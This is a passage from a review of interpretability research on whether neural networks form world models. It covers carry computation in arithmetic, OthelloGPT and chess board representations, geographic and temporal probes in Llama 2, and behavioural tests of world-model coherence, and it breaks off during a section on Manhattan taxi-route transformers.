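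Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model preferred one answer to the other. For close pairs of metric lengths, two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% of the variation. The two lengths on a common scale explained less than 4%. Intervening on the activations for these cues also shifted the answers more than interventions based on the alternatives did. The model seems to weigh the two cues against each other, which usually gives the right answer but can fail when the cues nearly cancel out.

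### Carries

Long additions make it harder to avoid carrying. A model that writes its answer from left to right must know the carry into each digit before it has written the digits that produce it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. They concluded that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential, and then effectively rounds it down. At a given position, the potential is

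$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots,$$

where $r_1$ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential at the hundreds position is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounded down, this gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry the first digit of the answer is 6. The full answer is 651.

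Small internal errors do no harm at 1.51, but at 1.98 they can push the estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high. The model's errors clustered near such thresholds. When the model wrote the wrong digit, a probe could often still recover the right one from the same activations. These results partly support Chollet's point about smooth transformations and carrying, but a running estimate of the carry is not an interpolation between remembered sums. The evidence comes mostly from probes and maps of the activations, so it is less certain that the model uses the carry potential in this way.

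Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, argues that no earlier study of a pretrained language model had found a circuit that passes a basic test: changing the circuit should change the output digit correctly, update the resulting carry, and leave the rest of the calculation intact. Most of the studies did not use problems with carries. The swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't meet this standard because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry 1, so the carry did not need to change.

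Dalton tried to change carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model that writes out its reasoning, at successive stages of its training. Probes could read the carries from the activations about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Dalton then chose pairs of problems in which changing the carry into one column should change only that column's digit. In a column with 3 and 4, for example, the digit should go from 7 to 8. The better of two methods for swapping activations gave the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases for the earlier version of the model and 8 of 64 for the final one, while the other method never worked.

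This doesn't show that the model lacks a usable carry. Dalton may have changed the wrong activations, or the carry may be spread across many places. If Olmo-3 represents carries as continuous quantities, as Qwen3-4B seems to, an edit that treats them as binary could also fail.

### What happens to arithmetic when memorized text is removed

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead edited the weights of OLMo-2 7B. Their method measures curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights move in a given direction. Averaged over a large sample of text, curvature is high for directions that affect predictions on many passages and low for directions that affect only a few. They removed the low-curvature directions from the MLP weights in three late layers and tested what the model could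 still do.

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model, including the correct products 80 and 160, but added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also affected rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed.

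Arithmetic suffered more than fact recall, which might suggest that the model retrieves its sums. Merullo and colleagues allow for this, but also suggest that exact calculation may need specialized directions that little else uses. The test can't distinguish a store of answers from an exact addition algorithm, because most text contains no sums and the model would rarely use either. The result does count against the idea that arithmetic relies on the same general machinery as logical reasoning.

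### Algorithm, retrieval or something between

These models do not add by looking up whole sums, since the same neurons handle many different sums and the same features work in journal citations and astronomical tables. Interpolation between remembered sums doesn't fit well either, because it should mostly produce answers that are slightly off. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-J a few worked examples and then tested it on new sums, 93% of its errors were multiples of 10. The last digit was right but the size was wrong, as expected if the model worked them out separately. The GPT-2-XL trained only on sums was often off by one, which better fits what Chollet's textbook describes.

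No one has shown that these models have an exact algorithm for addition in general. GPT-J got a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, and no intervention has reliably changed the carry in a pretrained model. Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism between algorithm and memorization, which seems right. The model has memorized the parts, such as the last digit of 6 + 9, but it computes the answer by combining them. This rules out slot-filling without computation, but not the retrieval of learned procedures. All of these models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that models of other sizes may learn different algorithms.

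Training data may explain why small specialized networks learn neater procedures than general-purpose models. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a small transformer on a million multiplications of four-digit numbers, chosen so that problems with many carries were common. Their best network got 89% of new problems exactly right without writing intermediate steps. It represented each carry as an angle on a ring. In one middle column, replacing the activations at a single position with those from a problem with a different carry changed the digit as predicted in up to 84% of cases.

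Satariyan and colleagues attribute the contrast with language models to training data that "never forced a systematic carry". This is plausible for the short sums in most of these studies, because when each number is a single token, a model can predict its training text well from a rough size and a last digit, without learning to carry. But the team did not test this explanation on a language model, and their own results show that data isn't the only factor. The same network reached only 1% when they removed the spaces between the digits. The GPT-2-XL trained only on sums also learned a cruder method than the one pretrained on text.

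A language model can also write down its carries. When Satariyan and colleagues let their network write out intermediate steps, it reached 100% accuracy. In Olmo-3, Dalton found that blocking attention to the written carry steps disturbed the later text more after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Earlier versions of the model also gave more correct answers when Dalton supplied them with reasoning written by the final version. A model that carries unreliably within a single forward pass may therefore still carry correctly when it writes out the steps.

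## Board positions inside networks trained on game moves

Board games allow a stricter test for world models than arithmetic does. Researchers can give a network only a list of moves, never the board itself, then calculate the exact position after every move and compare it with the network's activations.

The dispute over retrieval often conflates whether a network represents the board and uses it to choose moves with how it works out the board from the moves played. The network could work out the board with a compact rule that holds everywhere or with many local rules that are each only sometimes right. Either method could produce an accurate board, so a network that relies on local rules may still have a world model, and an accurate board doesn't establish that the network uses a compact rule.

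### Othello as a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting from four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

The moves show which squares are occupied, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. The colours are harder to work out, because a square can change colour many times and each change depends on the colours of other squares at that moment. Suppose D4 and E5 start out black, and D5 and E4 white. Black opens at C5, which traps D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. If White replies at C6, D5 is trapped diagonally between C6 and E4 and turns white again. If White replies at C4 instead, D5 stays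 black and D4 turns white. Neither list of moves includes D4 or D5. The colours are a fair test for a learned world model because no weighted sum of the moves gives them.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each move was one token, and nothing in the input indicated the rules, the board or which squares were neighbours. On new games, the network's top predicted next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Three members of the team, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a world model given earlier.

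There are far too many possible games for the network to memorize them all, but the test games might still have begun like games in the training set. Li and colleagues therefore trained the network again without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate rose only to 0.02%, which rules out recall of whole sequences. Li and colleagues note that some withheld games reach positions that also arise from other openings, but the network is given only moves.

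### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues then trained linear and nonlinear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The nonlinear probes were small neural networks. For comparison, they also probed an untrained network and one trained on about 140,000 games by human players, which predicted illegal moves in 5.17% of cases. The table gives the lowest error rate across layers.

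| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on human games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

A nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own, so the untrained network is an important control. The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong when applied to the untrained network, so it could not compute the board by itself from whatever traces of the moves that network preserves.

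To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They had to repeat the edit in later layers, because the network partly restored the original disc from information they had not edited. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12.

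In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board. The errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is the strongest evidence against nearest-neighbour matching, because no training game contains such a position for the network to take its moves from.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because their labels were black and white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly with these labels, compared with about 75% with black and white.

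The reason is that the rules are the same for both players, and the network always predicts a move for whoever is next. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for a disc of the opponent. Let $p$ be 1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The colour of the disc is then

$$c = m \times p,$$

with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can read $m$ or $p$, or add them together, but it cannot multiply them. A nonlinear probe can, which explains why it had succeeded with the original labels.

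A linear code also makes the board easy to edit. For each square, the probe gives one direction in the activations for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty". Later parts of the network take weighted sums of the residual stream, so adding a multiple of a square's "mine" direction changes the information they receive about that square and has little effect on information stored along other directions. When Nanda and colleagues added such vectors at every layer to change a disc's colour, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the more elaborate method. When they erased a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

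The network had another direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting that direction for one of those discs made the network play largely as if the disc had kept its old colour. Some attention heads attended only to moves by the player whose turn it was, and others only to the opponent's.

Very small networks can represent the board without using it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained smaller versions of the network in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. Even one with a single layer and a single attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from one-layer networks about as well as from the first layer of an eight-layer network, where it was right for 91% of squares. But editing the represented board changed moves as expected only in a four-layer network, not in a one-layer network. In the eight-layer network,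 edits worked best in the middle layers. The probes were nearly perfect in the last two layers, but edits there had no effect, probably because the network had already used the board by that stage.

OthelloGPT also seems to combine its internal board with shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that it has simpler methods for late positions, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Edits to the internal board still worked in those positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

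### Local rules

OthelloGPT has to work out many of the disc flips in parallel. A game can last 60 moves and each forward pass has only eight layers, so the model can't work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would.

In 2024, researchers who had examined individual neurons argued that the network does this with a bag of heuristics, meaning many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the neurons from that work. If the opponent has just played at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this second-layer neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

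Suppose B4 and C4 hold my discs and D4 holds one of the opponent's. When the opponent plays at A4, this traps my two discs, which change colour, so the rule is right about all three squares. Now suppose B4, C4 and D4 all hold my discs and E4 is empty. The opponent can still play at A4 if the move traps a disc along some other line. My three discs stay mine, so the rule is wrong about all of them and other parts of the network have to outweigh it. The rule also covers only one line in one direction, so the network needs other rules for the rest of the board.

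Singh and colleagues searched automatically for rule-like neurons by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts its neuron's activity from up to four successive yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons were active when a certain move was legal along a certain diagonal.

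They then tested whether the neurons did what the trees described. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that would each make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons matched to one of the patterns. If the trees were right, this should have affected the move's probability mainly when that pattern made the move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move lost at least nine-tenths of its probability in 34% of those positions, compared with 8% of positions where only the other pattern was present. The difference was smaller around the centre.

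The network still nearly always ranked the legal moves above the illegal ones, so other mechanisms must support the same moves. When Singh and colleagues replaced the rule-like neurons in entire layers with their decision trees, the predictions stayed accurate. Removing the neurons instead caused accuracy to drop sharply.

This is better evidence about how the network chooses moves than about how it computes the board. The rule-like neurons are concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers, which turn the board into legal moves. The earlier layers, which build the board, are harder to describe with decision trees. Singh and colleagues also mention circuits that carry flips from one move to the next and don't follow such rules. The A4 neuron belongs to the earlier stage, but the search doesn't show how much of that stage consists of similar rules.

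Pattern neurons might also be how a transformer implements a general rule. A move in Othello is legal if it traps discs in at least one of eight directions. An ordinary program would check each square and direction in turn. A network that made all these checks at once would need a separate detector for each pattern, and someone looking at the detectors one by one might see only a collection of local rules. If the detectors together cover every case correctly, they amount to a parallel algorithm. The A4 rule, however, is a heuristic in the sense used here, because it is often wrong and needs correction.

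Neither description supports the idea that the network matches the current game to stored ones. It may well have memorized rules for particular squares, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku has memorized the last digits of small sums. But it has to combine those rules to work out the board position, and the edits show it then uses that position to choose moves.

### Other architectures and other rules

OthelloGPT is a single small network, so researchers have checked whether the results depend on its design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. When the models started from random weights and trained on only 2,000 random games, 36 to 74% of their predictions were illegal. With the full set of games, the rate was below 0.1% for every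 model. Pretraining on ordinary language often made the results worse. When the models had to produce two moves at a time, the error rate was 2.8 to 6.2% even with the full set.

Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could closely align the activations of different models, which they regard as stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide. But the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, the models trained on random games still predicted illegal moves 24 to 38% of the time, so the alignment may reflect something other than an accurate representation of the board.

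In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip. In another, trapped discs disappear from the board, and the starting position and the test for a legal move also differ. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles which token stands for which square.

The networks used a shared representation of the board across games. Directions from a probe trained on normal Othello could edit the board in a variant nearly as well as directions from the variant's own probe. With scrambled tokens, the average similarity between the two sets of directions was initially only 0.03, where 1 means identical. After Chawla and colleagues rotated one set as a whole, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. They also rotated the activations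 partway through a run on normal Othello, and the network then predicted the right moves for the scrambled game. This worked at every layer except the last. The representation of the board therefore doesn't depend on particular sequences of tokens, as it would if the network stored surface patterns.

Many sequences of moves are legal in both normal Othello and the game that flips only the outermost discs, but produce different boards in each. Chawla and colleagues found a small circuit that determines which rules the network applies. An MLP layer marks the squares where the two games differ, and one attention head in the next layer passes this information on. Before any move had revealed which game it was, the network considered moves legal in only one of the games and gave 48% of their total probability to those legal in normal Othello. Pushing the circuit towards normal Othello raised this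 share to 68%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 1%. Doing the same to another attention head in that layer had no effect.

This arrangement resembles Chollet's account, in which a key selects a stored program. It fits the claim that networks store learned procedures, but the network still has to calculate the board from the moves, whichever rules it selects.

Most of this work concerns board positions rather than the rules that connect them. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) looked for traces of the rules in OthelloGPT's activations after three kinds of illegal move: moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs and moves out of turn. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three violations apart. They also built a detector that needs no labelled examples and measures how far the activations shift from one move to the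 next. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Splitting the activations into simpler features raised this to about 75%.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that these results are only correlations. A network that had computed the legal moves could react to an unexpected move without separately representing the rule that the move broke. The rules may also exist only in the weights, which determine how the network turns moves into a board. The circuit that switches between two sets of rules is better evidence, because changing its activations changes which rules the network follows.

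### Chess

Most of the Othello evidence comes from random games, and attempts to edit the internal board of the network trained on human games had gone poorly. This left open whether networks learn a board only from very large artificial datasets. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models on 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello set. The models read each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and all 100 of its sampled games differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

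Linear probes correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% in an untrained network. Karvonen then found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted it from the model's internal board. After the edit, 92% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece. Without the edit, only 40.5% were, mostly because the model kept moving the missing piece. The edits were less precise than those in Othello because they also blurred the positions of some other pieces.

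The chess models also estimated how good the players were. In games that began with 20 random moves, the larger model beat the chess program Stockfish, at a weak setting, 17% of the time. Adding a direction for high skill to the model's internal activations raised this to 43%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had led the model to predict weak play. If so, a model trained to imitate can play below its ability because the text so far looks like a weaker player's.

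Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, receives the board directly, so the question is whether its network calculates ahead. The engine normally combines the network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network alone, using a single forward pass. The study used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle had one best line of at least a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up.

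The researchers replaced the activations on single squares with activations from a slightly altered position. Doing this on the square where the follow-up move would land typically reduced the odds of the right first move by the equivalent of a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important unrelated square, the drop was from 50% to about 37%. One attention head often carried information from the follow-up move's square back to the first move's square. A probe could predict the follow-up move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

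Jenner and colleagues did not work out the exact procedure or test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that it does, and weak evidence that it looks as far as the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The mechanism varied a good deal with the type of position. The attention head Jenner and colleagues found was very important when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, but much less important in other positions. This looks more like a set of specialized mechanisms than one general search procedure.

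Look-ahead doesn't always determine the move the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the network's top-ranked move after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the top-ranked move at an intermediate layer was correct but the final output was different. Jenner and colleagues' tests showed that the look-ahead mechanism was active in these puzzles too. In 87% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A learned bias toward safe play had apparently overridden a solution the network had already computed.

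## Coordinates and dates decoded from language models

For a board game, researchers can calculate the exact state a model should represent. Ordinary text covers too much for that, so they have looked for representations of real-world properties with known values, such as the locations of cities and the years in which people died.

### Maps and timelines in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract coordinates and dates from Meta's Llama 2 models. They ran names of places, people and artworks, as well as newspaper headlines, through each model and saved the activations at the last token. They then trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or the date from these activations. The table gives the share of the variation that the probes explained on new names. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

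| Names | 7B model | 13B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39,585 places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| 29,997 places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| 19,838 places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| 37,539 historical figures (year of death) | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| 31,321 songs, films and books (release date) | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| 28,389 headlines (publication date) | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

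Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Asking for the coordinates before giving the name made almost no difference, so the information seems to be present with or without a request for it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports a similar map in all 17 models it covers, which range from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, with scores of about 0.43 to 0.68.

The map could also come from the probe rather than the model. If the activations recorded only which country a place is in, the probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training labels and put every French town in the middle of France. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing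 would score 0.5. Leaving out a country raised this error from 0.071 to 0.164 for the 70B model. The probe generally put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. Leaving out a borough of New York raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing, while leaving out all deaths from one century made little difference.

Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into degrees. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of labels for larger and smaller regions could produce the same result.

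To find evidence that the model uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark also searched for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's, and found several that tracked location or date. In the 7B model, fixing one "time" neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted after "was written in 19" in sentences about a famous song, film or book. Switching off one "space" neuron made the model worse at predicting "Europe" after a phrase about one of the tallest active volcanoes in the continent. These neurons therefore affect some relevant predictions, but the experiments don't show the model calculating anything from a position, such as the distance between two cities. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a fuller world model built on these representations as a conjecture.

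### What fixed word vectors already contain

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the place and year-of-death tests with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on which words tend to appear near it. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. A linear probe on such an average gives every word a fixed score for latitude and averages the scores, regardless of word order or context.

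Word vectors explained 0.50 to 0.59 of the variation in world coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 of the variation in year of death. Llama-2-70B explained 0.91 of the variation in coordinates. The names of eastern places have vectors close to those of British spellings such as "organising", while western places are closer to "UCLA" and "Purdue", and southern places to "dengue". Together, these words indicate roughly where a place is without stating its coordinates. A score of 0.5 is therefore no evidence that a network has computed a location. This comparison is much like the test that Li and colleagues set for a *learned* world model, except that the word vectors bring in knowledge from a large body of text.

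The gap between 0.59 and 0.91 is harder to interpret, because part of it comes from knowing what a name refers to. The averaged word vector for "Canary Islands" partly reflects uses of "canary" in texts about birds. Barenholtz therefore also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles. These scored 0.79 on coordinates, against about 0.9 for Llama-2-7B on the same places, and nearly matched it on year of death. But Barenholtz had supplied the right article for each name, whereas a language model must identify the referent itself. Llama was also more precise, with a median error of 758 km compared with 2,448 km. Its own input vectors, averaged over each name, did no better than static word vectors, so most of its advantage arises during the forward pass.

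Barenholtz argues that this advantage is mostly coarse sorting. Guessing the average position of each place's country would score 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for one set of word vectors.

The model may represent the layout of places within countries better than this suggests. When Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that country membership could predict, a new probe ordered places within countries better than the first, with a correlation of 0.55. Removing what the word vectors could predict as well lowered the correlation only to 0.46. On the United States dataset, where knowing the country doesn't help, the probes still scored 0.80 to 0.86. Knowing the state might account for much of that, and Barenholtz did not test word vectors on this dataset.

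### Why co-occurrence produces maps and circles

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why such different methods produce similar maps. Training word vectors amounts to summarizing a huge table of how much more or less often each pair of words appears together than chance would predict. Each word gets a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two words' lists entry by entry and adding the results gives roughly the pair's score in the table.

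Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words on a continuum such as dates or places, the score depends only on distance:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j).$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words appear together, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities, and $C$ is the same function for every pair. They found that this equation describes real text well for months and years.

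Take the twelve months, and suppose the score falls evenly from 3 for a month with itself to −3 for the month half a year away. (In real text, the fall is closer to exponential.) If each month gets only two numbers, the best choice is to put the months on a circle, 30 degrees apart. With a radius of about 1.58, the two-number summary gives these scores:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
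|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in the table | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Score from the circle | 2.49 | 2.15 | 1.24 | 0 | −1.24 | −2.15 | −2.49 |

A circle works because shifting every month forward by one leaves all the scores unchanged, and turning the circle by 30 degrees makes that shift. A straight line would have to separate two neighboring months, for example by putting December and January at opposite ends. If each month is represented by more than two numbers, the extra numbers add higher-frequency waves that correct the remaining errors.

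Years don't wrap around, so the same mathematics arranges them along a gently curving line. Places vary in two directions, so they form a curved sheet. A linear probe can recover a date or a coordinate by adding several of these waves. The predicted shapes matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

The waves may also explain a failure that Barenholtz reports. When the probe's training data left out a whole continent, every representation, including Llama's, did worse than guessing the average position. A sum of waves that follows a straight scale over one range can go badly wrong outside it, so this result doesn't rule out an internal map. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found a similar failure with news articles. An axis running from earlier to later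 articles ordered the days in between but failed for days outside that period. They attribute this pattern to gradual changes in what the news was about, rather than to a general sense of time.

### Two readings of the geometry

The map may be only a compressed record of which words appear together. This reading fits the retrieval view, since neighbouring cities should lie close together in the continuous database that Chollet describes. Alternatively, text may have these patterns because the world does, and a model may come to represent the world by summarizing them well.

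An experiment by Karkada and colleagues somewhat supports the second reading. They deleted every entry that paired two months from the co-occurrence table and trained word vectors on the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the vectors closely reproduced the deleted scores. The months' positions could be recovered from other words because the time of year affects so many of them. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" does the opposite.

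The circle is therefore more than a record of those pairs. But ordinary word vectors produced it, so a circle in a language model doesn't show that the model reasons about the calendar. The two readings mostly agree about where the geometry comes from. The retrieval dispute is about whether a network uses its map the way a driver uses a road atlas, which is only a summary of measurements but can be used to plan a route no surveyor recorded. Karkada and colleagues cite other studies in which language models use circular representations for modular addition, such as finding the month five months after November. Such use would be much stronger evidence than the circle alone.

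### Tests of whether models use spatial representations

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, changed the activations for city names in GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, so that a probe would decode a different location for each city. They then had the model complete a sentence saying which country the city was in. Moving the decoded location away from the true one cut accuracy to nearly zero, while moving it closer raised accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points. The drop is fairly weak evidence that the model uses the location, since a large change to the activations can also damage other information.

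Changing a city's represented location to a specific new place is a better test. Chen and colleagues edited GPT-Neo's representation of Tokyo to place it in Buenos Aires, then used a separate classifier to read the country from the model's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. By contrast, edits to a network's representation of a game board changed which moves it made. GPT-Neo's representation of location seems to have some influence on the country read from the last layer, but the model probably also stores the country separately.

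Other researchers have studied scenes described in the prompt, where the model can't rely on what it learned about particular places. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table." After reducing the activations to a few dimensions, they found that "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions. Adding "above" and "right" gave roughly the direction for diagonally above and to the right. In the full activations, however, the sums were about 67 degrees off on average.

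Tehenan and colleagues then added one of these directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The model gave the intended answer every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind". Even when this worked, the added direction may have made a word such as "above" more likely without moving the object in any scene the model represented. They made the change just before the model answered and checked only whether it produced the right word.

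In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which a model had to follow a list of movements, rotations and reflections and give the final position in a single forward pass. The order of the steps matters, so a fixed score for each word can't give the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 62% of the English problems right. When the researchers replaced activations in its middle layers with those for a different position, its answers shifted towards that position. This is better evidence of a world model in use than the map of cities, although probes explained only about 40% of the variation in position.

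The model did not seem to have one general representation of space. An and colleagues could not decode from its activations which direction a traveller was facing, and its answers to questions about direction were close to chance. Only 12 to 18% of the spatial features were shared between kinds of task. For navigation on a grid, however, *From Text to Space* (2025) describes a core set of units whose spatial model stays the same across prompts and tasks.

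In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could generalize beyond the places they had learned about. They fine-tuned three recent open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings, and withheld whole areas of each city. As a simple nearest-neighbour baseline, they copied the descriptions of the four nearest training locations.

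In the withheld parts of Los Angeles, copying scored 0.521 for similarity in meaning to the real descriptions. Models given coordinates as text scored 0.533 to 0.542, and models given a continuous encoding of the location scored 0.543 to 0.552, although coordinates as text had generally worked better for locations seen in training. Models given arbitrary grid labels, which don't indicate which areas are close together, did worse than copying.

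The fine-tuned models had therefore learned something about how descriptions vary across a city, but the margins were small, and the best results depended on a spatial encoding that the researchers supplied. Before fine-tuning, two of the three models scored below randomly chosen descriptions in both cities, and the third was only slightly better overall. The models may have scored poorly partly because they were unfamiliar with the style of the listings. But Llama 2's low scores for New York also suggest that a model with a good map of the world can still have a very poor map of a city.

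## Behavioural tests of whether a learned world model is coherent

A probe can find the right position in a network's activations at every step, but the network may still treat that position differently depending on the steps that led to it. Such a network would represent the state without having a coherent world model. To test for this, researchers have compared what a network allows next after different histories that lead to the same position, or looked at what it learns from a new task.

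Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a world model is coherent. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move on more than 99% of boards.

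Sequences of several moves can distinguish boards that allow the same next move. Suppose the first column has room for 1,000 discs and holds 998 on one board and 999 on another. Both boards allow another disc in that column, but only the board with 998 allows two more.

### Two measures of coherence

Vafa and colleagues based two measures on this idea. Let $q(s)$ be the true state after a history $s$, and let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that the network allows after it. In a coherent network,

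$$L(s_1) = L(s_2) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad q(s_1) = q(s_2).$$

The compression measure is the share of pairs of histories leading to the same state for which the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction measure uses pairs of histories that lead to different states. Its main score considers the continuations that are valid after one history but not the other, and gives the share of these that the network also allows after one but not the other.

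A network gives almost every continuation some small probability, so the researchers counted a continuation as allowed only if each step had a probability above 1%. The choice of cut-off can affect the scores. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that uses adversarial sequences and does not need a cut-off.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to transformers that had learned to give directions. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence contained the origin, the destination and a list of moves such as north or southeast. One training set contained shortest routes, another contained shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third contained random walks.

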